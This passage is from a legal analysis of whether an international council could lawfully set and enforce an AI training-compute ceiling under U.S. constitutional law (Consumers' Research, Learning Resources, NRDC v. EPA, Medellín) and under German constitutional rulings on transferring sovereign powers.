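The permissive view depends on the intelligible principle test staying lenient, and the Supreme Court kept it lenient in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the FCC to collect enough to support these programmes but set no maximum. The FCC set the charge for the first quarter of 2022 at 25.2 per cent of the companies' relevant revenue. The group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

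Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the scheme. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power, and courts must be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. The Court relied heavily on the word "sufficient", which it read to mean that the FCC could collect neither less nor more than the programmes needed. The statute also described whom to help and which services qualified. Those services could change with technology, but only within the statutory criteria.

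The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit. Kagan replied that under their rule, courts would uphold a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but strike down a tightly written law without a number. Similarly, a council free to set a training compute ceiling anywhere between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP would have numerical limits but almost no guidance. A better text would state which danger the ceiling must prevent, what evidence the council must consider and when it must relax the limit. The Court also requires more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy, so a halt to training would need fuller standards than a minor technical rule.

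The case also concerned the private company that manages the fund. The company estimates the programmes' costs and the telephone companies' revenues, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the charge. The challengers said the FCC approved the estimates automatically. The Court thought it did not matter how often the FCC changed them, as long as they could not take effect without the agency's approval. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further in a concurrence and doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

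This part of the ruling suggests a way to structure an AI halt. The council could recommend a ceiling, and an American agency could review it and issue it as a domestic rule under a statute with adequate standards. The agency could accept every recommendation without losing a court challenge for that reason. But it must also be free to refuse, and a refusal might put the United States in breach of the treaty.

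The American government's silence would probably not count as approval. FCC rules treat the charge as "deemed approved" fourteen days after publication, but by then the FCC has already reviewed the estimates and set the charge itself. If the American government let a new threshold stand under the Scher draft by not objecting, it would have reviewed nothing, so a court could easily distinguish the two arrangements.

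The opinion also shows the main gap in the Harvard note's argument. The Court described the scheme as an executive agency using executive power with a private company's advice, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh spelled out the same theory in a concurrence. If the test works because it identifies executive power, then it matters who receives the power, as critics of delegation abroad contend.

Kavanaugh's concurrence would offer more support for a law giving the President discretion over a halt than for one giving it to the council. He thinks nondelegation should play an even smaller role than usual in foreign policy and national security, citing *Curtiss-Wright*, and he adds that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in those areas. But he also thinks delegation to independent agencies raises serious problems, because voters cannot hold any elected official responsible for the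 agencies' decisions. One remedy he suggests is requiring Congress to approve such agencies' rules before they take effect. He was writing about American agencies, but his objection is stronger against a council that the President does not appoint.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that the scheme failed even the lenient test, since the FCC could decide what to fund and then set the rate to pay for it. The charge had risen from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025. He did not ask the Court to adopt the stricter test from his *Gundy* dissent, because the challengers had not asked for it. He also took some comfort from the limits that the majority had read into the statute. Those limits matter for defending an AI treaty, because the FCC won partly on the ground that it could not rewrite its own mandate. The technical organs in the AI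 drafts can redraw the boundaries of forbidden research, and a challenger could attack that power.

### Tariffs and the foreign-affairs exception

Eight months later, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court justices divided over how much these rules loosen in foreign affairs. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President respond to unusual foreign threats. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most imports. The Court held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

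The six disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that tariffs are exempt from it because they touch foreign affairs. In their view, the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and the power's effects abroad do not make it more likely that Congress gave it up in vague language. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine.

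Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He read the power to regulate imports as including tariffs, and he would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. Three justices refused to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, three would have exempted them, and three did not need to decide, so the Roberts passage is not a holding of the Court.

The disagreement matters most when a statute is vague. Congress could satisfy the major questions doctrine with an AI statute that expressly authorises a halt and specifies who may change the ceiling. Even so, a clear statute could fail the nondelegation doctrine if it gave too little guidance.

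Thomas offered a broader theory in a separate dissent. In his view, the nondelegation doctrine protects Congress's core power to make rules that take away life, liberty or property, which does not include power over foreign trade. On this theory, Congress could let the President set tariffs with hardly any guidance. Silverberg (2021) had argued in *Trading Power* that the doctrine also covers Congress's powers over foreign affairs, including foreign commerce.

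Even if Thomas is right, his exemption would probably not cover a ban on training inside the United States. Suppose an American company uses chips it already owns, in an American data centre, to build a model for American customers. Nothing crosses a border, and a ban would restrict how the company uses its own property, with its managers possibly facing prison for breaking it. Imposing such a ban looks like a use of the core power Thomas describes, and treating it that way fits the *Gundy* dissent he joined. His exemption fits much better with the parts of a halt that involve foreign trade, such as limits on importing chips, exporting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or selling computing time to foreign customers.

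Much of the American economy affects foreign trade. If domestic training were exempt because it affects that trade heavily, the exemption would be so broad that little would remain of the doctrine Thomas wants to revive.

### The statute behind the Kigali Amendment

A recent environmental case comes closer to a global limit on what private companies may do at home. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in 2020, almost two years before the Senate consented to the amendment. The Act requires the same reductions domestically, cutting the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and requires the EPA to divide the remaining amount among companies through tradable allowances.

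A refrigerant company challenged the Act, arguing that Congress had told the EPA to hand out allowances without saying who should get them. In August 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the nondelegation claim, and on 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

That refusal is not a ruling that the Act is constitutional. The Court receives several thousand petitions a year and hears around sixty cases, and it takes a case only if four justices vote to hear it. It usually gives no reasons for refusing. The justices may agree with the lower court, find the facts awkward, or prefer to wait until appeals courts disagree. The appeals court's decision remains a precedent in its own circuit, but other circuits need not follow it, and the Supreme Court can still decide the issue differently.

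The case is also only a partial precedent for an AI treaty. Congress wrote the schedule and gave the remaining choices to a domestic agency under the President. The Montreal parties cannot change an American company's allowance by voting. If someone petitions for a faster schedule, the Act lets the EPA decide whether to adopt it.

Congress could copy this design for AI by writing the 10^24 FLOP ceiling into a statute, setting a schedule for lowering it, and having an agency license any exceptions. Such a law would be much easier to defend constitutionally than one that automatically adopted a council's votes. But it would respond more slowly to surprises, which is the problem the treaty drafters wanted their council to solve.

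### A halt by executive agreement

A President might want to avoid Congress by signing an agreement with China and enforcing it under existing laws. The agreement could bind the United States internationally, but after *Learning Resources*, it would be hard to use one of those laws as the basis for a general ban on training at home.

IEEPA is the obvious statute to try, because it lets the President "prohibit" the use of property as well as transactions in it. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and the emergency must come largely from outside the United States. The President might reach a Chinese-owned data centre, but an American laboratory using its own chips would be harder to reach. Government lawyers could point to a foreign investor or customer as the foreign interest, but Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably think the government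 was drawing a huge domestic power from thin statutory language. Kagan's group could reject the argument on the ordinary meaning of the words. The three dissenters in the tariff case might be more receptive, but they would have to accept that the statute covers domestic training, and they would still need two more votes.

Other laws offer little more. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. A duty to report is far milder than a ban, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export-control laws mainly govern what leaves the country.

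Past executive agreements give the President some support. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld measures that carried out an agreement with Iran to free American hostages, including the suspension of private claims against Iran. But the majority in *Learning Resources* treated that decision as very narrow. In *Medellín*, the Court also refused to give legal force to President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts obey the international judgment, because his wish to honour an international promise did not give him the domestic power to carry it out.

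Adding an international council would weaken the President's legal position. If existing statutes do not let the President set a ceiling on domestic training, he has no such power to give the council. Even if a court found that power in a statute, it would also have to decide whether Congress had allowed him to share it with foreign governments, and none of these laws clearly allows that.

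## The view that a treaty body may bind the country but not the people in it

A third group of American lawyers accepts that a council of states may bind the United States, but denies that the council's decisions are law for Americans. On this view, they don't bind a person or company until Congress passes a statute or an agency acts under one. Suppose Congress had enacted a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a council later lowered the ceiling to 10^23. The United States would have an obligation to the other parties to apply the lower ceiling, but a laboratory in California could still lawfully train a model at 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

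### Bradley's presumption

The law professor Curtis Bradley made the best-known case for this position in a 2003 article in the Stanford Law Review. He took the constitutional objections to international delegation seriously, and proposed that courts address them by presuming that the decisions and orders of international institutions are not self-executing, rather than by striking down treaties.

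The main objection to delegation is that outsiders end up making law for Americans. If courts do not apply the council's decision directly, the council does not make domestic law. Its decision gives Congress a reason to legislate, but Congress may refuse, delay or comply in a different way. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, quotes Bradley's description of this step as "the filter of the U.S. democratic process". Under this approach, the United States can still join the treaty, and judges do not have to decide how much power is too much to give away.

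Ku, who made the early constitutional case against delegation, wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) that he and Bradley both think the presumption can deal with most, though not all, international delegations. Ku and the law professor John Yoo would go further than Bradley and extend it to most modern treaties.

One of the exceptions is a treaty body's power to amend the treaty. When a council lowers the ceiling, it changes the United States' obligations to other countries, whether or not any court enforces the change, so the Senate has arguably lost its vote on a new commitment. The other exception Ku mentions is the North American Free Trade Agreement, which let arbitration panels review American decisions on import duties. Those panels had power over how American law applied to particular importers.

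So the presumption answers the Article I objection better than the Article II one. A senator who worried about New START's commission would still worry about the Scher draft, because its Executive Council can amend the agreement without sending the changes back to the Senate. But an unwanted obligation between governments is less serious than an unwanted criminal law, and the senators would at least have approved the amendment procedure.

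### The methyl bromide case

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, came close to Bradley's approach in a dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting, and it damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it so that developed countries would stop producing and importing the chemical by 2005. The ban exempted "critical uses" to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" them.

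The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) describes how the exception worked. In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November, then held an extraordinary meeting the following March and allowed 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also repeated two conditions from an earlier decision: a country was to permit new production only after taking all feasible steps to reduce the need for the chemical, and only if its stocks could not meet that need.

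The EPA then issued a rule that allowed the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the conditions. From the record, American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005, so little new production may have been needed. The EPA had also let other users draw on the stocks and had not rechecked whether 8,942 tonnes was the feasible minimum. The agency replied that it had kept to the agreed quantities and that the rest of the parties' text was only encouragement.

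Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that the Protocol authorised the parties' decisions, so a rule that violated those decisions was inconsistent with the Protocol and therefore unlawful.

Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the court, rejected this argument. If the decisions were law, he reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President and Senate. American judges try to avoid a constitutionally doubtful reading of a statute if another reading is plausible, and he thought one was. He held that the decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them.

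He also noted that nothing in the Protocol stated that these decisions bound domestic courts, and that its text on critical uses mentioned no conditions. He called the provision an "agreement to agree", which courts usually do not enforce between private parties either. The parties had also met again to set the 2006 exemptions without using the Protocol's procedure against countries that break it. He therefore concluded that the decisions were international political commitments, which countries enforce by negotiating.

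Randolph imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fossil fuel. He argued that if delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. The example is persuasive for a vague treaty, but the Protocol banned a named chemical and expressly left the exceptions to the parties. A council that sets a numerical training ceiling under a detailed treaty would be closer to the Protocol case than to Randolph's example.

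The court held that Congress had not given domestic effect to the treaty body's decisions, partly because the court wanted to avoid deciding whether Congress could. It did not hold that Congress may never do so. Ku's first reaction at Opinio Juris described the court as rejecting what it suggested would be an impermissible delegation, and "suggested" is about the right strength for the opinion's constitutional passages.

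### Judge Edwards and the formal adjustments

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wanted the ruling to decide as little as possible. He thought the case was settled because the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts, and because the decisions filled gaps where the Protocol had no details rather than interpreting ambiguous words in it. He did not rely on the nondelegation doctrine, and he stressed that the court had not decided whether Americans must obey the judgments of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey.

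The judges also disagreed about a precedent, *Committee of United States Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* (1988). The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, had ruled in 1986 that American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful and must stop. Congress approved more money for the Contras anyway. Americans living in Nicaragua sued to stop the funding, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them. Randolph took that decision to show that ICJ rulings give American judges no standard for reviewing what an agency does. Edwards thought the court had simply applied the later-in-time rule, since the funding statute was newer than the UN Charter. No newer statute had overridden the Montreal Protocol, so he thought the precedent did not apply.

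His reading fits the facts of the Nicaragua case well, but the 1988 opinion also supports Randolph's point. The Supreme Court later quoted it in *Medellín* for the idea that the UN Charter's article on ICJ judgments calls on governments to act.

NRDC and the EPA agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not formal "adjustments" to the Protocol. This concession mattered because the Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, which bind every party. If the parties had used an adjustment to cut the American allowance, Randolph could not so easily have called it a political commitment or found that Congress had left it out of the statute.

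Congress had been more cautious about methyl bromide. A 1998 amendment required the EPA to follow the Protocol's phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and to be no stricter. This bound American companies to a schedule that legislators could read before they voted. A statute on AI could likewise adopt the treaty's ceiling as it stood on a given date, so that a later reduction would require a new vote in Congress. If Congress instead defined the treaty to include future ceilings, a court would probably have to address the constitutional problem that Randolph avoided.

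### The option the court left out

Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, wrote in *NRDC v. EPA* on Opinio Juris that he had never heard anyone there suggest that the parties' decisions had no legal force at all. In his view, the court had considered only whether the decisions were political promises or rules that domestic courts enforce. He thought they could instead have bound the United States under international law without being enforceable in American courts, like rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

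Hollis also doubted the court's evidence. The other parties may have taken no action against the United States because they agreed with the EPA that it was complying. He feared that courts would use the same reasoning to deny legal force to other bodies' decisions, such as the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling.

The law professor John Knox, commenting on Hollis's article, explained why the court may have avoided the middle option. The Clean Air Act required exemptions to be consistent with the Protocol. If the parties' decisions bound the United States internationally, that requirement might have brought them into American law. To keep the decisions out, the court had to treat them as political commitments even between states. This is the best explanation of an otherwise odd ruling. A loose instruction in an AI statute to act "consistently with the treaty" would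 likewise leave judges to guess whether Congress meant to include the council's later decisions.

Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, went further and argued that the decisions were enforceable law. He relied on the Clean Air Act's instruction not to read the Act in a way that weakened the country's duty to implement the Protocol, which is a reasonable point about what Congress wanted. He also quoted the Protocol's statement that decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", but that statement is about adjustments, so it does little to show that the parties' decisions on critical uses were binding too.

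The court could perhaps have avoided the constitutional question. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a case note published by the American Society of International Law, points out that the court never decided whether the parties could attach conditions when they permitted production. The government had argued that they could only permit production or refuse it. If the government was right, most of NRDC's case would have failed under the Protocol itself.

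### *Medellín v. Texas*

Two years later the Supreme Court gave the middle option much firmer support in a death-penalty case. A treaty on consular relations requires the police to tell arrested foreigners that they may ask their consulate for help. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had broken this rule for 51 Mexican nationals, and it required American authorities to review their convictions and sentences, even for those who had raised the violation too late under state law. One of the 51 was José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder.

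President George W. Bush responded in February 2005 with a memorandum stating that the country would meet its obligation "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration gave notice that the country was leaving the separate protocol under which Mexico had brought the case. The Texas courts refused to reopen Medellín's case, and he went to the Supreme Court.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Medellín by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Chief Justice Roberts found no sign in the treaties that the Senate had meant ICJ judgments to take effect directly in American courts. He relied on the UN Charter's words "undertakes to comply" and on its remedy for noncompliance, an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought the Senate had meant to keep the option of not complying, which the President and Congress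 would lose if American courts had to enforce every ICJ judgment automatically.

A judge could reason similarly about the AI drafts. Under the drafts, other states would respond to a breach themselves, in extreme cases with military force, and there is no provision for a lawsuit in a domestic court.

The President's memorandum failed for a related reason. When the Senate approves a treaty on the understanding that it needs legislation, it leaves that step to Congress, and the President cannot take it alone. He may still use other lawful means to obtain compliance.

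Roberts denied suggesting that treaties "can never afford binding domestic effect to international tribunal judgments", and he wrote that an agreement to give them such effect could be valid if it was consistent with the Constitution. He added that Congress could pass a statute giving ICJ judgments "wholesale effect". These remarks leave more room for binding international decisions than the D.C. Circuit's warning did, though the Court did not have such a statute before it. It also did not decide whether a treaty could let a council make general rules, rather than let a court settle a dispute about past events. Ku thinks the treaty's wording could have supported either result and that concern about delegation decided the case, but the opinion rests mainly on the wording.

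After *Medellín*, courts have less need to call a treaty body's decision a "political commitment," as *NRDC* did. A court today could accept that an AI council's decision bound the United States and still refuse to enforce it against a company.

### Decisions of the Security Council

The Security Council might also order a halt. Its decisions bind UN members more clearly than decisions under the Montreal Protocol bind that treaty's parties, but even they do not automatically give Americans rights in court. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a group including Congressman Charles Diggs sued to stop the American government from dealing with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia, which South Africa was occupying unlawfully. A Security Council resolution had called on states to avoid dealings that implied the occupation was lawful. The D.C. Circuit held that even if the resolution bound the United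 States, private citizens could not enforce it without legislation.

Diggs wanted to make the government obey the resolution. A company resisting an AI halt would instead argue that a resolution gave officials no power over it. The reasoning in *Diggs* does not settle that argument, but together with *Medellín* it strongly suggests that the company would be right.

In the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, Congress authorized the President to carry out economic sanctions ordered by the Security Council by restricting trade, transport and communications between the United States and a foreign country. The act could help with a ban on selling computing time abroad, but it would be a doubtful basis for stopping an American laboratory from using its own chips in Texas.

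### Whether "binding" becomes an empty word

The aftermath of *Medellín* is probably the best evidence for the critics. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority, urged Texas to provide the review voluntarily. A bill in Congress to require it did not pass. The ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although the obligation was still binding.

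Critics also object to the ruling's legal reasoning. In *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*, a debate on the decision between Cruz, Sloss and colleagues, the law professor David Sloss argued that the Court had abandoned the text of the Constitution, which expressly makes treaties supreme law. Sloss (2012) says a judge should first work out what the treaty obliges the country to do, and then ask which American institution has the duty to do it. He thinks courts often confuse the two steps. The words "undertakes to comply" help mainly with the first. Similarly, the AI drafts' promise to "ban and prohibit" large training runs shows what the country must do, but perhaps not whether a court, an agency or Congress must carry it out.

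Law & Liberty's *Facilitating not Hindering American Compliance with International Law* argues for the opposite default, under which binding international judgments would apply as American law unless Congress passed a statute to reject them. Congress finds it hard to pass legislation, so whichever default is in place often stands. Applying this rule to an AI council would make compliance much more reliable. But if the council lowered the ceiling on training, the new limit would become law without any action by Congress, which is what opponents of delegation fear.

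Daugirdas accepts that Bradley has identified a real constitutional concern but thinks he neglects the risk that Congress will not act. She describes three kinds of statute that could fill the gap:

- Congress could pass a separate statute for each decision. An AI council that changed its ceiling every year would need a new American law every year, and each failure to pass one would put the country in breach.
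- It could promise in advance to implement all the council's decisions. One vote would be enough, but the D.C. Circuit thought such a statute might recreate the delegation problem. Daugirdas thinks the court was wrong.
- It could authorise the executive branch to implement the decisions without requiring it to. American officials would then review each one, but Congress might find itself with little influence after the first vote.

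Supporters reply that ordinary treaty practice already works this way, in Britain as well as the United States. In *Medellín*, neither the prisoner nor his supporters could name a country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts. *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley 2009) likewise separates a treaty's force between countries from its status at home. A foreign government that signs a treaty with the United States should know that Congress may still need to pass a law to carry it out.

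This is a good answer to the charge that the obligation is meaningless. Governments comply with many rules that no court enforces, because they want others to comply too. The answer is weaker for an AI halt, where even a short delay could matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the main implementing statute until October 1998. A frontier training run usually lasts a few months, so a similar eighteen-month gap could leave time for several runs above the new ceiling. China might reasonably hesitate to stop its own companies based on a promise that Congress would legislate later.

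Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring each state to pass its domestic law before the treaty takes effect, much as Congress passed its HFC law early. This would secure the original ceiling, but it would secure later reductions only if the statute also set out how an agency would adopt them.

### A company told to stop training

Suppose the Scher draft is in force, but Congress has passed no statute to carry it out, and the technical body orders an American company to pause a training run. The United States now has an international duty to see that the run stops, but under American law the order is only a request from a foreign body.

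Prosecutors could not charge the company for ignoring the order, because federal crimes have to come from a statute and most lawyers think a treaty cannot create a crime by itself. An agency could not fine the company without authority from Congress. The President would need some other source of authority to order the company to obey, because under *Medellín* he cannot make a treaty of this kind into domestic law. A rival laboratory or campaign group that sued to enforce the pause would probably lose under *Diggs*.

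Similarly, without a statute or warrant, the company could ordinarily refuse to let the AI inspectors in. Daugirdas notes that when Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a warrant from an American judicial official before international inspectors could enter private premises without consent.

Within the relevant laws, the government could still ask the company to stop, buy from other suppliers or use existing export controls. Foreign governments could restrict the company's business in their own countries. The order might have direct legal force in the Netherlands, so the company could have to stop a training run there but be free to continue one in Texas.

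If Congress passed an implementing statute that contained only the original ceiling, the company would have to respect that ceiling but could ignore a lower one set later. If the statute let an agency adopt later ceilings, the company would have to obey them once the agency issued a valid rule. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency changes would be especially hard to carry out without that agency power, because Congress would rarely pass a law before they expired.

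An extension could produce a similar gap. If Congress enacted a five-year ban and the council then voted for a sixth year, the company could resume training on the day the statute expired, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

If the council instead lifted the halt by raising the ceiling, and Congress did nothing, the company would still have to obey the old American limit. The United States would normally not be in breach, because the council would be permitting larger runs, not requiring countries to allow them. The need for domestic action therefore makes tightening the halt slow and damaging to relations with other countries, but Congress can delay a return to training without breaking any promise to them.

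## The German Constitutional Court's view that sovereign powers may be transferred within limits

Germany's Basic Law has included a clause on transferring power to international institutions since 1949, because its drafters wanted the new state to be able to join such institutions. German disputes are therefore mostly about how much power the country may transfer, by what vote, and how clearly parliament must describe it. The United States Constitution has no clause that mentions treaty bodies, so American lawyers have to argue from provisions about Congress, the President and the courts.

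### The provisions

Article 24(1) requires a statute to transfer sovereign powers, and on the usual reading an ordinary majority in the Bundestag, the elected parliament, is enough to pass it. That is a lenient requirement, because a transfer changes who holds powers that the Basic Law assigns to German institutions. A formal amendment to the Basic Law would need two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit.

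Article 24(2) of the Basic Law allows Germany to join a system of mutual collective security and accept limits on its sovereign rights in order to keep the peace. The Federal Constitutional Court, which has the final word on the Basic Law, held in 1994 that NATO can be such a system.

Article 59(2) covers treaties in general. If a treaty concerns Germany's political relations or a matter of federal legislation, parliament must approve it by statute before the President ratifies it. The approving statute also makes the treaty part of German law, but courts apply a provision directly only if it is precise enough.

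Article 23 of the Basic Law, in its present form since 1992, requires a statute and the Bundesrat's consent for a transfer of sovereign powers to the European Union (EU). A transfer that amends or supplements the Basic Law in substance needs a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Even that majority cannot override Article 79(3), which protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal structure.

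Unusually, ordinary voters can enforce many of these limits. The Court reads the right to vote as a right to elect a parliament that still has something to decide. A voter can therefore complain to the Court, without showing any other injury, that parliament has given away too much power.

### American missiles on German soil

In 1979 NATO governments agreed to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe if arms talks with the Soviet Union failed. The talks failed, and in November 1983 the German government gave its final consent without asking parliament for a new statute. The Greens in the Bundestag sued, arguing that the government needed statutory authority before it could accept the missiles.

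The Federal Constitutional Court (1984) rejected their claim by seven votes to one, but only after finding that the government had transferred sovereign powers, which the government denied. Granting the right to decide on the missiles' use was a transfer, because Germany could no longer decide alone what happened from its own territory, though stationing them was not a transfer in itself. The American President had to consult the allies if time allowed, but Germany had no veto.

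Article 24(1) does not require a transfer of sovereign powers to be irrevocable, so Germany's ability to withdraw its consent made no difference. The judges also did not think a transfer had to include the power to give legal orders to individual Germans, which NATO lacked in this matter.

Article 24(1) posed a harder problem because it allows transfers to international organisations but not to foreign states. The Court solved this by treating the American President as a special organ of NATO when he decided whether to use the missiles. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would raise the same problem because it requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve large training runs. A German court would have to decide whether a Chinese inspector in a Frankfurt data centre was acting for the coalition or for China. If the inspector was acting for China, Article 24(1) would not directly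 cover his power.

The transfer still needed a statute, and the Court found one in the laws by which parliament had approved NATO membership and the presence of foreign troops in 1955. Neither law mentioned these missiles or expressly gave NATO the power to launch them. But the Court reasoned that international organisations develop in steps, and that parliament need not legislate for each step if the founding treaty describes the process specifically enough. How specific it must be depends on the subject, and the Court accepted "relatively open provisions" for a defensive alliance because weapons and threats change quickly. A fundamental change to the alliance's programme would have needed a new law.

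Justice Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz dissented. He objected that, on the majority's reasoning, the parliament of 1955 had given the government indefinite permission to accept weapons nobody could then imagine. He thought a formal rule protecting parliament should not be loosened to suit what is practical in diplomacy. His objection is hard to answer from the text of the North Atlantic Treaty, which mostly provides for consultation and recommendations.

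Supporters of an AI treaty would quote the majority, since training methods change at least as quickly as missiles do. But the case concerned defence, where the Court reviews the government's assessments only for manifest arbitrariness, and deploying the missiles did not force a private company to close.

### Maastricht, Lisbon and the powers parliament must keep

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the EU and prepared the way for the euro. Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official, was among those who challenged Germany's approval of it. In 1993 the Court let the treaty stand but set conditions that it has applied ever since. Parliament must define the transferred powers clearly enough for voters to tell what it has given away. The Bundestag must keep substantial tasks. If European institutions go beyond the programme that parliament approved, their acts do not bind anyone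 in Germany.

In 2009, the Court reviewed the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU. The treaty contained several shortcuts, including clauses that let governments move from unanimous to majority voting in some fields without a new treaty. The Court accepted the treaty but struck down part of the accompanying German legislation because it gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too little say in how these shortcuts were used. Parliament then passed a law listing the steps that the German representative in Brussels may agree to only after a statute authorizes it.

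The Court also held that Germany may not give an organisation the power to decide the extent of its own powers. This could be a problem for both AI drafts, because their technical organs can change which research is forbidden. The Court would probably accept a power to add a training technique that meets a stated test, but a power to forbid whatever research the organ came to think dangerous would look much more like a power to extend its own mandate.

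The judges named fields where a democracy particularly needs room to decide for itself, including criminal law, taxation and the use of force. The AI drafts involve criminal law because they require states to punish restricted research. A treaty that leaves the offences and penalties to the Bundestag would be much safer than one that lets a council define new crimes.

### How far a treaty may develop without parliament

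In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept that provided for crisis operations beyond the defence of members' territory. The German government agreed to it without asking parliament to pass a statute approving it. The PDS, a left-wing party in the Bundestag, argued that NATO had in effect rewritten its treaty.

The Court disagreed in 2001, finding that the governments had not meant to conclude a new treaty and that the concept developed the existing one within its purpose. But it held that a government would violate the Bundestag's rights if it helped to take a treaty beyond the programme parliament had approved. A collective security system was also not allowed to turn into something that no longer served peace.

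The ruling gives the German government a lot of freedom once a treaty is in force. The 1984 judgment had already held that government declarations made under an existing treaty do not each need a new statute, even if they have serious consequences. A German delegate could therefore vote to lower an AI training ceiling without asking the Bundestag, unless the approving statute required it. The Bundestag could still question ministers, control the budget or replace the Chancellor, but these powers are poorly suited to influencing a single vote on the ceiling.

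### A patent court and a nearly empty chamber

Germany's first approval of the Unified Patent Court, a common court for most EU members, failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of the Bundestag's members, more than an ordinary statute requires. The Bundestag approved the agreement unanimously in March 2017, but only about 35 of its roughly 630 members were present, and a two-thirds majority would have taken about 420 votes.

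The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) declared Germany's approval of the Unified Patent Court Agreement void by five votes to three, after Ingve Stjerna, a patent lawyer, filed a constitutional complaint as a voter. The agreement would give the new court exclusive power over many patent disputes, and the court's orders to seize assets or inspect premises would take effect directly in Germany. The majority held that taking cases away from German courts changed the Basic Law in substance, so parliament needed the two-thirds majority required for an amendment.

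The patent court was not an EU institution, but Article 23 still applied because the treaty creating it was closely tied to the EU's programme. States had used a treaty after failing to agree on how to create the court within the EU.

The majority said it was strict about procedure because Parliament can repeal an amendment but cannot easily recover a power it has given to another body under international law. This reasoning applies even more strongly to the AI drafts because their withdrawal terms are burdensome. The majority added that if a transfer is invalid, every measure based on it lacks authority in Germany.

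The three dissenters thought voters should not be able to sue over a formal error alone and feared that such lawsuits would obstruct politics. Parliament passed the act again with the required majority. New complaints followed, and ratification could continue only after the Court rejected the requests for injunctions in June 2021, according to epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys.

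The delay was harmful, but it came before Germany had ratified the treaty. The Court hears challenges to a statute approving a treaty after parliament has voted and before the President signs it, and the President by custom waits for the result. If Germany ratified first, it might take on a duty to other states that its constitution forbids it to carry out. An AI treaty could go through the same review, so other governments would learn before ratification whether Germany could lawfully keep its commitments.

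### The bond purchases

A valid transfer does not protect everything the organisation later does. From 2015 the European Central Bank bought government bonds worth about two trillion euros to raise inflation, which was too low. Several Germans argued that the bank was making economic policy, a power member states had not handed over. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018.

In May 2020 the German Court refused to follow that judgment. It held that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's effects on savers, house prices and public debt against its monetary aims, and that the Court of Justice had failed to review this properly. Both had therefore exceeded their powers. The German Court also held that the German government and the Bundestag had violated voters' rights by not objecting, and it ordered the German central bank to stop taking part after three months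 unless the ECB supplied its reasoning. The ECB supplied documents, the Bundestag accepted them, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany and closed them in December 2021.

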